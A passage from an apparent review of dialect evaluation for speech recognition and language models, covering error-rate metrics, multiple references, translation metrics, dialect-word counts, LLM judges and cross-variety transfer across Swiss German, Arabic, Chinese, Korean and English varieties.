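|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,493 | 0.8 |
| Same meaning, different wording | 2,211 | 10.7 |
| Partly wrong | 1,805 | 11.8 |
| Wrong | 241 | 2.2 |

Akeret concludes that only 13.8 of the 25.6 points are real errors, slightly less than the sum of the last two rows. This figure depends on Akeret's own rules for what counts as the same meaning, including a list of dialect synonyms, and on a check of just 60 transcripts. In that check, 40 percent of the transcripts that the program had called partly wrong differed from the reference only in wording, so Akeret also gives a lower estimate of 8.5 points. But even if the program had called 20 of the 60 transcripts partly wrong, the true share that differ only in wording could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. The examples clearly show that WER counts many acceptable transcripts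 as errors, but the exact proportion is uncertain.

Scoring can also make a recognizer look too good if it was trained on the test recordings. Akeret trained the original Whisper on the test set, with no other Swiss German, and then tested it on 200 of the same recordings. Its WER fell from 25.7 to 13.88 percent, lower than the 17.5 percent another developer had published for this test. Phi-4-multimodal, a language model that accepts speech, reached 3.9 percent after the same training.

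According to Akeret, systems score well on the test mainly by matching its writing conventions. The test's makers asked people to say written Standard German sentences in dialect, then used the original sentences as references. The references therefore follow the conventions of written German, such as the past tense *machte*. A recognizer that learns these conventions will score better even if it understands the dialect no better, and it may lose this advantage on recordings whose references follow other conventions.

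The experiment doesn't show that conventions are the main cause, because the model could also have memorized the sentences. Separating the two would require training on different sentences written in the same style. Akeret points to a system by Timmel and others that was trained in a similar way and reached 12.1 percent on another Swiss German test. About half of its training data came from the research group that made the test, but the training and test sentences were different. That training data also contained hundreds of hours of Swiss German speech, so the system could have learned the dialect as well as the conventions.

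Akeret nevertheless lists this system as "contaminated", along with another whose developers also kept training and test data separate. The evidence of contamination is stronger for the system that scored 17.5 percent, because its documentation lists the test among the data used for training and evaluation.

The paper also understates the gain from ordinary training. It reports a gain of 0.08 points from 1,367 hours of Swiss German, but that figure compares the trained model's score on all 5,750 recordings with the original model's score on the 200 easier ones. On the full test, the gain was 3 points. Scoring the same transcripts against references that two groups of people had written independently, in different styles, would be a fairer way to measure the effect of conventions.

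### Several references

People spell dialect words differently even when they all try to transcribe faithfully. For *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* (2017), four people transcribed the same Egyptian Arabic recordings and disagreed on about 13 percent of the words. If one person's transcript were scored against another's, its word error rate would be around 13 percent.

One remedy is to accept a word if it appears in any of several reference transcripts. In the Egyptian challenge, using all four references lowered a baseline recognizer's WER from an average of 63.2 percent to 58.0. The effect was much larger in *WERd* (2017), which used a two-hour test of dialectal Arabic. Its recognizer had a WER between 40 and 50 percent against each of five references, but 25.3 percent against all five together. Part of this drop came from foreign words such as "BBC", which some transcribers wrote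 in Arabic letters and others in Latin ones.

Extra references can also hide errors, because any one transcriber's mistake becomes an acceptable answer. Each added reference can lower the error rate but not raise it. Scoring a dialect with five references and a standard variety with one would therefore make the gap in error rates between them look too small.

Transcribing every recording several times is also expensive. *WERd* tries a cheaper method, which collects spelling variants from social media and accepts them as matches. When only one of the five reference transcripts was used, accepting these variants lowered the error rate from 46.2 to 34.3 percent, a little over half the drop from using all five. However, the method needs a large supply of dialect posts, and *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026) notes that most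 Indian languages don't have one.

### Counting characters and simplifying spelling

The *character error rate* (CER) uses the same formula as WER but counts characters, so one unexpected letter counts as one wrong character instead of a whole wrong word. Turning the Bernese clause above into its Standard German version takes 15 character changes, and the standard version has 39 characters including spaces, so the CER is 38 percent. This is less than half the WER of 86 percent.

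But a small change in spelling can change the meaning greatly. Whisper's transcript *Zeug mir alle Erinnerungen* has "beget" instead of "show", yet it differs from *Zeig mir alle Erinnerungen* by only one character in 26, a CER of 4 percent. A transcript with the wrong verb therefore gets a far better CER than a faithful transcript in Bernese spelling. CER can also underestimate the work of correcting a transcript. On keyboards for Indian scripts, one wrong character can force a user to retype the whole word.

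Character error rate (CER) also depends on the choice of reference. Whisper large-v3's CER on the Swiss German recordings was 12.7 percent against Standard German references and 26.1 percent against dialect ones. Whisper base still beat XLS-R when scored against the Standard German references but lost to it against the dialect ones.

Testers can also simplify the spelling of both texts before comparing them. Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026), who built the Arabic speech benchmark Arab Voices, remove vowel marks and punctuation and replace several forms of the letter *alef* with one. This keeps common spelling differences from counting as errors, but it also erases some real distinctions, such as the one between the Arabic words for "asked" and "leaked". *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* warns that in Indian languages such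 rules often delete essential vowel signs and produce misleadingly low error rates.

### Whether the meaning survives

People can judge directly whether a transcript keeps the speaker's meaning. In the ratings of Bavarian commands that the previous section described, Whisper large-v3 kept the meaning of 25 of the 125 commands, while XLS-R kept the meaning of only four. The WERs alone, 81.2 percent for Whisper and 90.5 percent for XLS-R, suggest that both models' transcripts are nearly useless.

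WER can also make transcripts of standard speech look more useful than they are. XLS-R's WER on the Standard German versions of these commands was 29.8 percent, yet its transcripts kept the meaning of fewer than half of them, since one wrong word can spoil a short command. Blaschke and colleagues used one annotator, who answered "no" in doubtful cases, so a more lenient annotator would probably have accepted more transcripts. Using several annotators who speak the dialect would show how much the results depend on one person's judgment.

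A cheaper test is to use the transcripts for a later task, such as sorting sentences by topic, which can also show which reference is more informative. For Swiss German, a recognizer's WER against Standard German references correlated almost perfectly with how much its transcripts helped or hurt text models compared with written dialect (−0.96 to −0.99, depending on the text model). With dialect references, the correlations were only −0.65 to −0.73. This makes sense because the text models had learned the task from Standard German, so a faithful dialect transcript was less useful to them. For Bavarian, the two kinds of reference predicted the results about equally well.

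### Error rates for Arabic dialects

Arab Voices combines existing recordings of MSA and 14 dialects. Sullivan and colleagues tested 14 recognition models without training them on the benchmark's data. The table gives the lowest WER and the lowest CER any model reached, and the two sometimes came from different models.

| Variety | Lowest WER | Lowest CER |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Levantine | 23.5% | 9.0% |
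| Ta'izzi-Adeni (Yemen) | 28.8% | 22.2% |
| Sanaani (Yemen) | 34.6% | 20.6% |
| Egyptian | 34.8% | 19.4% |
| Sudanese | 36.0% | 14.9% |
| Najdi (Saudi Arabia) | 46.9% | 26.7% |
| Hijazi (Saudi Arabia) | 53.5% | 29.7% |
| Gulf | 53.7% | 33.4% |
| Mesopotamian (Iraq) | 71.2% | 62.3% |
| Tunisian | 74.3% | 39.3% |
| North Mesopotamian (Iraq) | 75.5% | 53.9% |
| Algerian | 78.0% | 37.2% |
| Moroccan | 79.7% | 45.6% |
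| Hassaniya (Mauritania and nearby) | 83.2% | 42.2% |

Every dialect has at least twice the WER of MSA, and six have about seven times as much or more. Spelling differences probably account for some of the gap. Algerian has a higher WER than Mesopotamian but a much lower CER, which suggests that more of the wrong Algerian words were close to the reference. Recording conditions also differ, since the Mesopotamian test consists mainly of telephone calls and most of the MSA test comes from YouTube.

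The best model for Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) was also the best for only six of the 14 dialects. It was the largest version of Meta's Omnilingual that generates text with a language model, and its word error rate in Moroccan was 103.8 percent. A smaller Omnilingual model without that component had error rates of 79.7 percent in Moroccan and 13.5 percent in MSA. A developer who chose between the two by their MSA scores would pick the worse one for Moroccan users.

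Broad dialect labels can hide large differences in WER. Within Levantine, the lowest WER was 45.6 percent for recordings labeled Palestinian but 11.2 percent for those labeled Syrian, which was close to the MSA result.

A few very bad transcripts can also dominate an average. On North Mesopotamian, a smaller and faster version of Whisper had a WER of 368 percent, apparently because it sometimes failed to stop generating text. On Sudanese, Qwen3-Omni had a WER of 40 percent but a CER of 1,630 percent, probably because some transcripts contained very long strings without spaces, each of which counts as one wrong word but many wrong characters. Reporting the median, or the share of recordings with a low error rate, would make such failures easier to recognize.

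### Chinese dialects and English accents

In *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested commercial and open speech recognizers on spontaneous speech, most of it from recent online videos. The table gives the character error rate (CER) of four systems on six Chinese dialects. The first row is the average for Chinese talks and conversations on 12 specialist subjects, such as law and medicine. The researchers did not select these recordings for dialect.

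| Speech | FunASR-Realtime | Azure | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist subjects | 3.1% | 5.9% | 5.2% | 9.8% |
| Yue (Cantonese) | 6.1% | 11.8% | 32.1% | 39.8% |
| Wu | 17.0% | 33.7% | 65.5% | 73.3% |
| Xiang | 19.9% | 43.3% | 54.3% | 60.6% |
| Jin | 22.8% | 36.5% | 44.9% | 53.8% |
| Min | 27.7% | 67.2% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Gan | 43.2% | 58.4% | 68.4% | 66.1% |

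ElevenLabs did slightly better than Azure on the specialist subjects but worse on all six dialects, with almost three times Azure's error rate in Yue. FunASR-Realtime was the best of the 17 systems on every dialect. Alibaba develops FunASR-Realtime and employs several of the benchmark's makers, so a test by another group would be useful.

The dialects' error rates are not fully comparable with one another because the Min references are Mandarin translations, while the references for the other five dialects represent what the speakers said. The Min scores therefore measure translation. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that transcribers often had to choose characters by sound, and that several choices can be reasonable. CER counts reasonable choices that differ from the reference as errors, which may exaggerate the dialect gap by an unknown amount.

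English spelling is more settled, so this problem affects the scores for English accents less. The lowest WER for each accent was 7.0 percent for Indian, 10.8 for Filipino, 12.4 for Singaporean, 13.0 for Chinese, 15.3 for Japanese and 23.7 for Scottish. Scottish, the hardest accent for the systems, is spoken mostly by native speakers. The benchmark has no matching recordings in a standard American or British accent, so these figures don't measure how far each accent falls behind the standard.

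### When the standard test picks the wrong recognizer

Tu and colleagues also ran 12 of their systems on FLEURS, a widely used speech test. They label its Arabic part as Egyptian, but Sullivan and colleagues describe it as MSA read aloud by Egyptians. The table compares three of the systems on this part and on GigaSpeechBench's spontaneous Egyptian speech, and gives each system's rank among the 12.

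| System | WER on FLEURS | WER on spontaneous Egyptian speech |
|---|---|---|
| Meta OmniASR 3B | 7.8% (1st) | 52.4% (6th) |
| Whisper large-v3 | 11.0% (2nd) | 69.8% (10th) |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.8% (3rd) | 41.2% (1st) |

Someone choosing a model by its FLEURS score would pick Whisper over Gemini, although Whisper made far more errors on the Egyptian recordings. The tests differ in more than dialect, since spontaneous speech in online videos is also noisier and less orderly than reading aloud.

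Two tests of the same dialect can produce very different error rates. Whisper large-v3's word error rate for Egyptian Arabic is 35.7 percent in Arab Voices, about half its rate in GigaSpeechBench. The tests use different recordings and may also standardize spelling differently before scoring. An error rate for "Egyptian Arabic" is therefore only a rough guide to how a recognizer will perform on a particular service's recordings.

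## Scoring text that a model writes in dialect

Text that a model writes in dialect is harder to score than a transcript, which has to match what a speaker said. A model that replies in Egyptian Arabic or translates a news story into Swiss German can choose among many good sentences, each with several acceptable spellings. Tests of understanding can't replace tests of writing, because a model can understand a dialect without being able to write it. Al Kautsar and colleagues tested both abilities with their conversations from 13 Arab countries. Models had to choose a culturally appropriate reply from three options, translate conversations from MSA into the local dialect, and write the next line of a conversation in that dialect. The table compares two open models of similar size.

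| Test | Hala-9B | ALLaM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reply, MSA | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Choosing a reply, dialect | 73.3% | 39.8% |
| Translating into dialect, BLEU | 12.2 | 19.6 |
| Translating into dialect, GPT-5's rating from 1 to 5 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Next lines that software identified as the right dialect | 1.6% | 36.3% |

Hala was the best of the ten open models at choosing replies in dialect, but its translations into dialect were almost entirely MSA. A developer who tested only understanding, even with dialect questions, would pick Hala over ALLaM for a service that has to write dialect. The last three rows come from three kinds of automatic score, each of which can be inaccurate on dialect.

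### Overlap metrics and learned metrics

BLEU calculates the share of a translation's words that also appear in a human-written reference translation, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference. chrF compares sequences of up to six characters, combining the share of the translation's sequences found in the reference with the share of the reference's sequences found in the translation.

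*A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2023) contains three Swiss German sentences that illustrate the difficulty. The first, *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde*, means that six members of staff have been treated for injuries. The second means the same but spells three words differently, as *Sächs*, *sy* and *wäg*. The third keeps the first sentence's spelling but replaces *behandlet* (treated) with *beschtraft* (punished), so it means that the staff were punished because of injuries. The table uses the first sentence as the reference and counts the full stop as a word, as BLEU software usually does.

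| Matches with the reference | Different spelling | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Two-word sequences | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Three-word sequences | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Four-word sequences | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| BLEU | 37 | 59 |
| chrF | 81 | 81 |

BLEU scores the sentence with the wrong meaning more than 20 points higher than the correct one. chrF gives partial credit for *Sächs*, but a harmless change of a few letters still lowers the score as much as a change from "treated" to "punished".

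Learned metrics are language models trained to predict people's ratings of translations. COMET uses XLM-R, a multilingual model, to convert the source sentence, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and is then trained on ratings from past translation competitions. BLEURT is similar but doesn't use the source sentence, and some versions of COMET don't use a reference. In principle, a learned metric could treat *si* and *sy* as the same word. But XLM-R's training text contained no Swiss German, and the ratings often concern Standard German, so the metric may score standard spellings higher. Aepli and colleagues also cite earlier findings that learned metrics still depend heavily on overlap with the reference.

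### A test with two Swiss German dialects

In 2023, Sun and others proposed a test for such metrics that compares a sentence with a version in another dialect and a version whose meaning has changed. A metric fails if it rates the version with the changed meaning as close to the original as the dialect version, or closer. Aepli and colleagues report that existing metrics were unreliable on pairs such as Brazilian and European Portuguese, and that further training on several dialects improved them. They adapted the test to Swiss German because both Portuguese varieties have fixed spelling, while Swiss German spelling varies even within one dialect.

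One translator from the Bern region and one from the Zurich region translated 1,997 English news sentences into their dialects. Ten translation systems per dialect then translated the same sentences, and native speakers rated the results from 0 to 100 without seeing the human translations. Aepli and colleagues took pairs of different translations of the same sentence that had both received 100, and created a third version by changing the meaning of one. A metric passes if it scores the altered version below both good translations, and the gap between the altered version and the lower-scoring good translation is larger than the gap between the two good ones.

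| Metric | Passed, Bern | Passed, Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 13.5% | 19.4% |
| chrF | 12.1% | 14.5% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 25.0% | 29.8% |
| COMET, 2022 version | 24.3% | 30.6% |
| COMET with extra Swiss German training | 32.0% | 34.7% |

Aepli and colleagues compare these results with a random pass rate of 50 percent, which seems too high. If a metric drew three scores evenly at random from a range, the altered version would score lowest a third of the time. In half of those cases, the gap between it and the middle score would be larger than the gap between the top two, so the random pass rate would be one in six, or about 17 percent. By that standard, BLEU and chrF did about as well as chance, and COMET did better but still failed most items.

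The test is also strict. A metric that scored the two good translations 90 and 70 and the altered one 60 would fail, even though it ranked the altered one last. The failure would still matter to a developer, because the metric would penalize a difference in spelling or wording more than an error in meaning.

The metrics were much better at comparing whole systems than at scoring single sentences, since individual errors partly cancel out. Across the ten systems, the 2022 version of COMET correlated at 0.90 with people's ratings in both dialects, while BLEU correlated at 0.73 for Bern and 0.59 for Zurich. On single sentences, COMET's rank correlation with people's ratings was only about 0.2. The researchers had chosen the systems for their noticeable differences, so the high correlations don't show that COMET can tell two good systems apart.

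Extra training on 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web helped most. It raised the sentence-level correlation of the researchers' own COMET model from 0.18 to 0.29 for Bern and from 0.19 to 0.32 for Zurich, but made the model worse on other languages. Adding random typos to the training sentences helped less.

These results describe metrics from 2022 and earlier. Newer ones may do better, but researchers still use the older kind. Al Kautsar and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 43.4 BLEU when translating Arabic dialects into MSA and 27.6 when translating MSA into dialects. They caution that part of this gap may come from the metrics, which probably work better on standardized languages. The metrics may also account for part of the difference between dialects. GPT-5 scored 36.6 for Egyptian and 15.8 for Tunisian, but the lower Tunisian score could be due to more variable spelling as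 well as worse translations.

Overlap scoring can also favor a model that doesn't write dialect at all, because dialect and MSA share many words and text left in MSA still matches part of a dialect reference. Gemma-2 9B produced much more dialectal text than Hala but scored only 7.1, compared with Hala's 12.2. Gemma's translations also seem to have lost more of the meaning, and a developer can't tell from BLEU alone whether a low score reflects lost meaning or a failure to write dialect.

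### Counting dialect words

If overlap with a reference is unreliable, a tester can instead count the words in the output that appear on a list of known dialect forms. Han found that this count can be badly misleading when the same list helped create the training data.

Korean dialect recordings exist, but their licence forbids sharing them, so developers would like to train on software-generated dialect instead. Han built KoDialectBench, which has 1,000 items from five regions, to measure how well generated text replaces real dialect data. Copies of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, were trained on either 8,600 real examples or 8,600 generated ones. *Recovery* is the improvement from generated data divided by the improvement from real data. For example, the original model's dialect writing scored 45.2 on chrF when compared with real speakers' sentences. Real data raised the score to 64.2 and generated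 data raised it to 58.1, so recovery was 12.9 / 19.0, or 68 percent.

Word counts gave much higher figures. Han used one count to measure how dialectal the output was and another to measure whether it matched the requested region. After the model was trained on 26,600 generated examples, recovery on region match was 119 percent. Taken at face value, this would mean that imitation dialect taught the model more than the original did.

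Han then found that the rules for generating dialect could produce every form on the scoring list in all five regions, including all 12,790 forms for Jeju. The rules insert these forms into the training text, the model learns to write them, and the scorer counts them. Real speakers also use dialect forms that are missing from the list, and a model trained on their speech gets no credit for those. The count therefore mainly measures how well a model has learned the list.

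To test this explanation, Han split the list of forms before generating any text. The rules could use 80 percent of the forms, and the scorer counted only the other 20 percent. The table compares two models trained on 8,600 examples each, one whose training rules included the scored forms and one whose rules did not.

| Recovery | Scored forms available to the rules | Scored forms withheld |
|---|---|---|
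| Dialect words in the output | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Match with the requested region | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Translating dialect into standard Korean | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying a sentence's region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Writing dialect, compared with speakers' sentences | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The word counts fell sharply, while the three measures that don't use the list rose slightly. The 8.1 percent means that the second model seldom produced dialect forms missing from its training, whereas the model trained on real speech had learned many of them. The second model could still have written a fair amount of dialect, since the scorer excluded the forms in its training. Neither 91.8 nor 8.1 percent is a good estimate of general dialect ability. The other measures suggest that generated data achieved roughly two thirds of the improvement, though chrF has the spelling problem described above, and no speakers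 rated the output.

A second sample of generated text, again without the withheld forms, gave almost the same result, 8.4 percent. The comparison is imperfect because about a third of the two models' source sentences differed and each result comes from a single training run. But Han also scored the same model output against different lists of forms. Median recovery was −55 percent when the rules could produce none of the listed forms, 33 percent when they could produce half, and 85 percent when they could produce all. The lowest figure is very unstable because even real data brought little improvement on those lists, but the steady rise comes entirely from the choice of list.

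Developers can guard against this by setting aside part of the word list for scoring before they generate any training text. They have to remove those forms from every region's rules, since a form on one region's scoring list may appear in another region's rules. They also need to check endings, because Han's scorer recognized dialect endings too, and 2.8 percent of the training sentences therefore still contained something it would count. A scoring list from an unrelated source, such as a published dialect dictionary, would be a stronger safeguard, and Han calls this the most important next step.

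### Training a model to write dialect

A count of dialect features is even riskier as a training target than as a test. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tried to train three small open models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They first trained all three on the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries. They then gave some copies ordinary instruction-following training and trained others on answers that Multi-VALUE had rewritten in one of the three varieties. Finally, they compared three training methods. Two of them, GRPO and GSPO, reward the model's own answers, and 80 percent of the reward depended on how many dialect features a classifier detected. The third, DPO, trains the model to favor a dialect answer over a standard one.

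After training on the corpus and ordinary instruction data, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 56.1 to 65.6 on language tests reworded in AAE and from 56.4 to 64.9 on identifying varieties of English. But models at this stage still wrote almost no dialect. A benchmark with dialect questions and standard answers would have measured the improvement but not shown that the model could answer in only one variety.

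Training on rewritten answers did change the output. Two speakers per variety compared answers from versions of Llama 3.1 8B without knowing which was which. In comparisons that weren't ties, they judged the dialect-trained version more dialectal 84 percent of the time for Indian English and 87 percent for Northern British English. The figure for Australian English was 48 percent, so its speakers saw no consistent difference.

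The reward was less successful. GRPO raised the classifier's feature score the most, but the speakers did not pick its answers as the most dialectal for any variety. They most often chose DPO for Indian and Northern British English, and GSPO for Australian English. Painter and colleagues blame the feature list, which comes from the eWAVE atlas. The atlas records features that occur somewhere in a variety, so an answer full of them may not sound like any real speaker. The ranking of the three methods is uncertain because there were so few judges and their agreement was modest, and close to zero for Australian English.

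### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to grade the text. Its grades can conflict with other automatic measures. In an extreme case from the study of Arabic conversations, GPT-5 wrote the next line of Algerian conversations, and the model grading those lines gave them an average rating of 0.963 on a scale from 0 to 1. GlotLID, a program that identifies languages, labeled only 4.5 percent of the same lines as Algerian Arabic.

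The two figures measure different things. The first is an average quality rating, so fluent and sensible lines could score well even in the wrong dialect. GPT-5 also graded its own writing. The second is the share of lines that GlotLID labeled as exactly Algerian. GlotLID often confuses neighboring dialects, and when Al Kautsar and colleagues accepted any North African label, 92.9 percent of GPT-5's lines for the region's countries passed. Most of the Algerian lines therefore probably received a label such as Moroccan or Tunisian. It is unclear whether those lines really were in another dialect or GlotLID can't recognize written Algerian. No line written for Libya, Sudan, the Emirates or Yemen received the exact label, for any of the models that the study breaks down by country.

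The researchers could check GlotLID by running it on the dataset's Algerian conversations, which Algerian speakers translated. If it labeled only 5 percent of those lines as Algerian, the low figure for GPT-5 would be weak evidence that the model fails to write in Algerian dialect. Algerians could also read a sample of the model's lines and say where the writer seems to come from.

Al Kautsar and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with people's only for the meaning and fluency of translations in four dialects, which don't include Algerian. On the five-point scale for meaning, the judge's ratings of GPT-5's translations into dialect differed from people's by 0.04 to 0.40 points on average. The judge was less accurate for Qwen3-8B, a weaker translator that made more errors, with average differences of 0.92 to 1.76 points.

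GPT-5 also rated the speakers' own dialect translations at 3.9 out of 5, below Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 4.2 and its own at 4.5. Self-preference can't fully explain this, since Gemini's translations also scored higher than the speakers'. The annotators who wrote the human translations were told to avoid literal translation, and a judge that checks a translation closely against its source may give freer translations lower scores. Because these scores rank both models above the speakers, they can't show how close the models come to writing like speakers.

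Painter and colleagues used a different company's model, Microsoft's Phi-4, as a judge alongside their human annotators. Excluding ties, the table gives the share of comparisons in which Phi-4 and the annotators each judged the dialect-trained model's answer more dialectal than the ordinary model's.

| Variety | People | Phi-4 | Phi-4 with a list of dialect features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian English | 48% | 43% | 81% |
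| Indian English | 84% | 71% | 96% |
| Northern British English | 87% | 32% | 60% |

If the speakers' judgment is right, Phi-4 usually preferred the wrong answer for Northern British English when it didn't have the list. The list raised all three figures, which brought Phi-4 closer to people's judgments on Northern British English but much further from them on Australian English. Because the list came from the same atlas as the rules used to rewrite the training answers, Phi-4 may have been finding the features that those rules put in, much as Han's scorer did.

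Oh and colleagues considered language models' knowledge of dialect too limited for them to judge it reliably, so DialectLLM turns the writing task into a multiple-choice one. The model is given a conversation and several versions of the next reply, each in a different variety of English, and has to choose the one that suits the user. The best models chose correctly about 70 percent of the time. This format gives a clear right answer, but it tests whether a model can recognize a suitable reply, and a model that can do so may still use American English when it writes its own reply.

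Many studies don't check their LLM judges in the language being scored. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers that use such judges beyond English. Fifteen relied on models from a single family, and eight reported no comparison with human ratings or known answers. Another study used its judge in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. The survey recommends having people rate at least a sample in each target language and using a metric such as chrF alongside the judge to catch output in the wrong variety. An unexpected spelling could also lower the chrF score, so a low score is only a reason to have a speaker read the text.

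### Standard continuations of African American English

A model may also replace a user's dialect without being asked. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested this with 17,479 AAE tweets and SAE versions of them written by Google's Gemini. The researchers split each tweet into a beginning and a continuation. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, a model could continue with "Imma stay in my room" or "I'm going to stay in my room".

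The SAE continuations were more predictable to all six open models, which have 14 to 70 billion parameters, even after a beginning in AAE. The preference for SAE was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Results varied more when the models had to choose between the two continuations. After an AAE beginning, Phi-4 chose SAE 60 percent of the time. Gemma-3 chose AAE 63 percent of the time, but only 43 percent in a later test on 2,000 of the tweets, so it may not be a real exception.

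Predictability is weak evidence that models prefer SAE itself. Gemini wrote the SAE versions, and text from one language model may be easier for another to predict than a tweet. The dataset also contains AAE that Gemini translated back from its own SAE versions. Comparing the two kinds of Gemini text would show how much of the difference comes from dialect. The tests also don't show whether models would correct AAE, because the researchers supplied both continuations. Asking models to shorten or proofread AAE messages, then counting the dialect features that disappear, would measure correction directly.

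A second experiment suggests that the models can write AAE better than they normally do. The researchers computed the average difference between a model's internal activity on AAE and on SAE, then added a small amount of that difference to the model's activity as it wrote. This technique, activation steering, requires no further training. It raised the share of AAE continuations chosen after AAE beginnings by 18 to 24 percentage points, while choices after SAE beginnings changed by less than 3 points. Three AAE speakers from the research team then compared steered and ordinary continuations, both freely written, of 200 AAE texts without knowing which were which. They found the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73 percent of cases and the ordinary one in 10 percent. They also called 35 percent of the ordinary continuations exaggerated, compared with 5 percent of the steered ones.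 A simple count of dialect features might have scored that exaggeration as an improvement.

### Whether a model should answer in dialect

Fewer than half of the German dialect speakers surveyed by Blaschke and colleagues wanted dialect output, so a rule for scoring such output may measure something users do not want. Speakers may also want less dialect from an assistant than they use themselves. Oh and colleagues showed speakers of six varieties of English pairs of replies. The first reply in each pair had the dialect features a user might write, and the second had only those that DialectLLM's linguists had approved for an assistant. On average, the speakers preferred the second reply in 81 percent of pairs and the first in 4 percent. They objected to informal or exaggerated features such as *youse* and the filler *like*. The preference was weakest for Indian English, at 53 percent.

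The restrained replies were still in the user's variety, with local words and spellings. An Irish user might well want the assistant to write *hot press* but not to address her as *ye*. These findings are evidence against imitating a user's grammar, but they don't show whether the speakers would have preferred a reply in American English.

Painter and colleagues argue that every speaker should have the option of replies in their own variety, though not everyone needs them. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites two 2025 studies of writing tools and chatbots. One found that Black users were hurt when software corrected their AAE, and the other that they wanted to decide when a model uses it. The need for dialect also depends on the task. A user may be content with a tax answer in the standard variety, but an assistant that shortens her message to her sister should keep the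 dialect, because the text is hers.

A test of dialect writing would therefore need different scoring for different requests. When a user asks for a reply in Algerian Arabic, speakers of that dialect should judge whether the reply is in it. When she asks the model to edit her dialect text, the test should count the dialect features it removed without being told to. When she writes in dialect but requests neither an edit nor a dialect reply, the model should not lose points just for replying in the standard language, and speakers' preferences are a better guide than any count of features.

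## How far results carry over from one variety to another

Most dialects have no tests for most tasks, so developers often have to rely on results from the standard variety or from another dialect. Whether that works depends on what they want to know. Scores on the standard variety may predict dialect scores poorly but still rank models in the same order as a dialect test would. Even if they predict both scores and rankings well, developers can't infer from this whether training a model on standard text will improve its dialect scores.

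### Predicting a dialect score from a standard score

The broadest comparison is still *DIALECTBENCH*, which in 2024 combined existing datasets for ten tasks in 281 varieties. It groups these into 40 clusters, each containing one well-resourced variety, usually the standard, and its close relatives, some of which count as separate languages. Most results come from mBERT and XLM-R, two small models that were already several years old by then.

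The table gives the average relative gap within clusters for four tasks. In the first column, the models learned the task from English examples only. In the second, they learned the grammar tasks from each variety's own examples, and the name and topic tasks from examples in the cluster's main variety. A negative gap means the other varieties scored higher than the main one.

| Task | Trained in English | Trained within the cluster |
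|---|---|---|
| Finding which words depend on which | 15.7% | 26.4% |
| Labelling nouns, verbs and so on | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Finding names | 22.3% | −28.6% |
| Identifying topics | 12.5% | −1.9% |

The average gap of −28.6 percent comes almost entirely from Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, whose cluster has a gap of −1,163 percent. A relative gap can be that negative only if the main variety's score is close to zero. If all 27 clusters in this task count equally, leaving out Sorbian changes the average to about +15 percent. The published formula also averages in the main variety, whose gap is zero by definition, so the reported gap for a cluster with one standard variety and one dialect is only half the dialect's gap.

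When models learned from English, some clusters had almost no gap. The gap was −0.9 percent for dependency parsing in the cluster that includes Portuguese and −2.2 percent for topic classification in Norwegian, but 60.6 percent for topic classification in Kurdish. Question answering also showed little difference within clusters, but part of that test uses transcripts of people from different regions reading the same questions aloud. The benchmark's makers point out that those results mainly reflect accents and transcription errors.

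They also warn that the datasets differ in quality, size and subject, so a difference in scores may have nothing to do with dialect. For example, the best score for judging whether a text is positive or negative was 94.6 in Tunisian Arabic and 58.9 in South Levantine Arabic, but the texts come from separate collections. Training data is uneven too. Only 20 of 37 varieties had their own training examples for word dependencies, and the average gap on that task was larger with such training than without it.

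Datasets can also make a gap look too small. Srivastava and Chiang cite a warning that three Arabic "dialects" in SIB-200, the topic dataset that *DIALECTBENCH* uses, largely overlap with Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). When they left these three out of their own study, the average dialect score fell by 1 to 2 points.

Matching texts more closely avoids part of this problem. *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews in Taiwan and Mainland Mandarin that gave the same hotel the same rating. Language models consistently did worse on the Taiwan reviews. The two groups of guests may still have written about different things, so the match is looser than with parallel items.

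### What predicts the size of the gap

Developers could estimate the gap without a dialect test if it depended on something easy to measure. Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, looked for predictors of the gap in machine translation and speech recognition, with about 30 dialects for each. The best predictor was lexical similarity, based on how often each word occurs in the dialect and in the variety with the best results. Its correlation with translation quality relative to that variety was 0.69 from dialect into English and 0.48 into dialect. (The paper's table gives these figures, but its text describes the link as stronger for translation into dialect.) In speech recognition, dialects with more similar words or vowels had smaller increases in error rate.

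Performance did not correlate significantly with the number of speakers, or consistently with wealth. Where income per person was higher, translation into English was slightly better, but multilingual speech recognition was worse.

A correlation of 0.69 accounts for about half of the variation, which is too little to replace testing the dialect directly. The gap between standard and dialect scores also depends on the model. Kantharuban and colleagues found that translation systems with higher standard scores tended to have larger gaps, most clearly in Finnish. A developer who measured the gap on an old system and subtracted it from a better system's standard score could therefore still overestimate the better system's dialect score.

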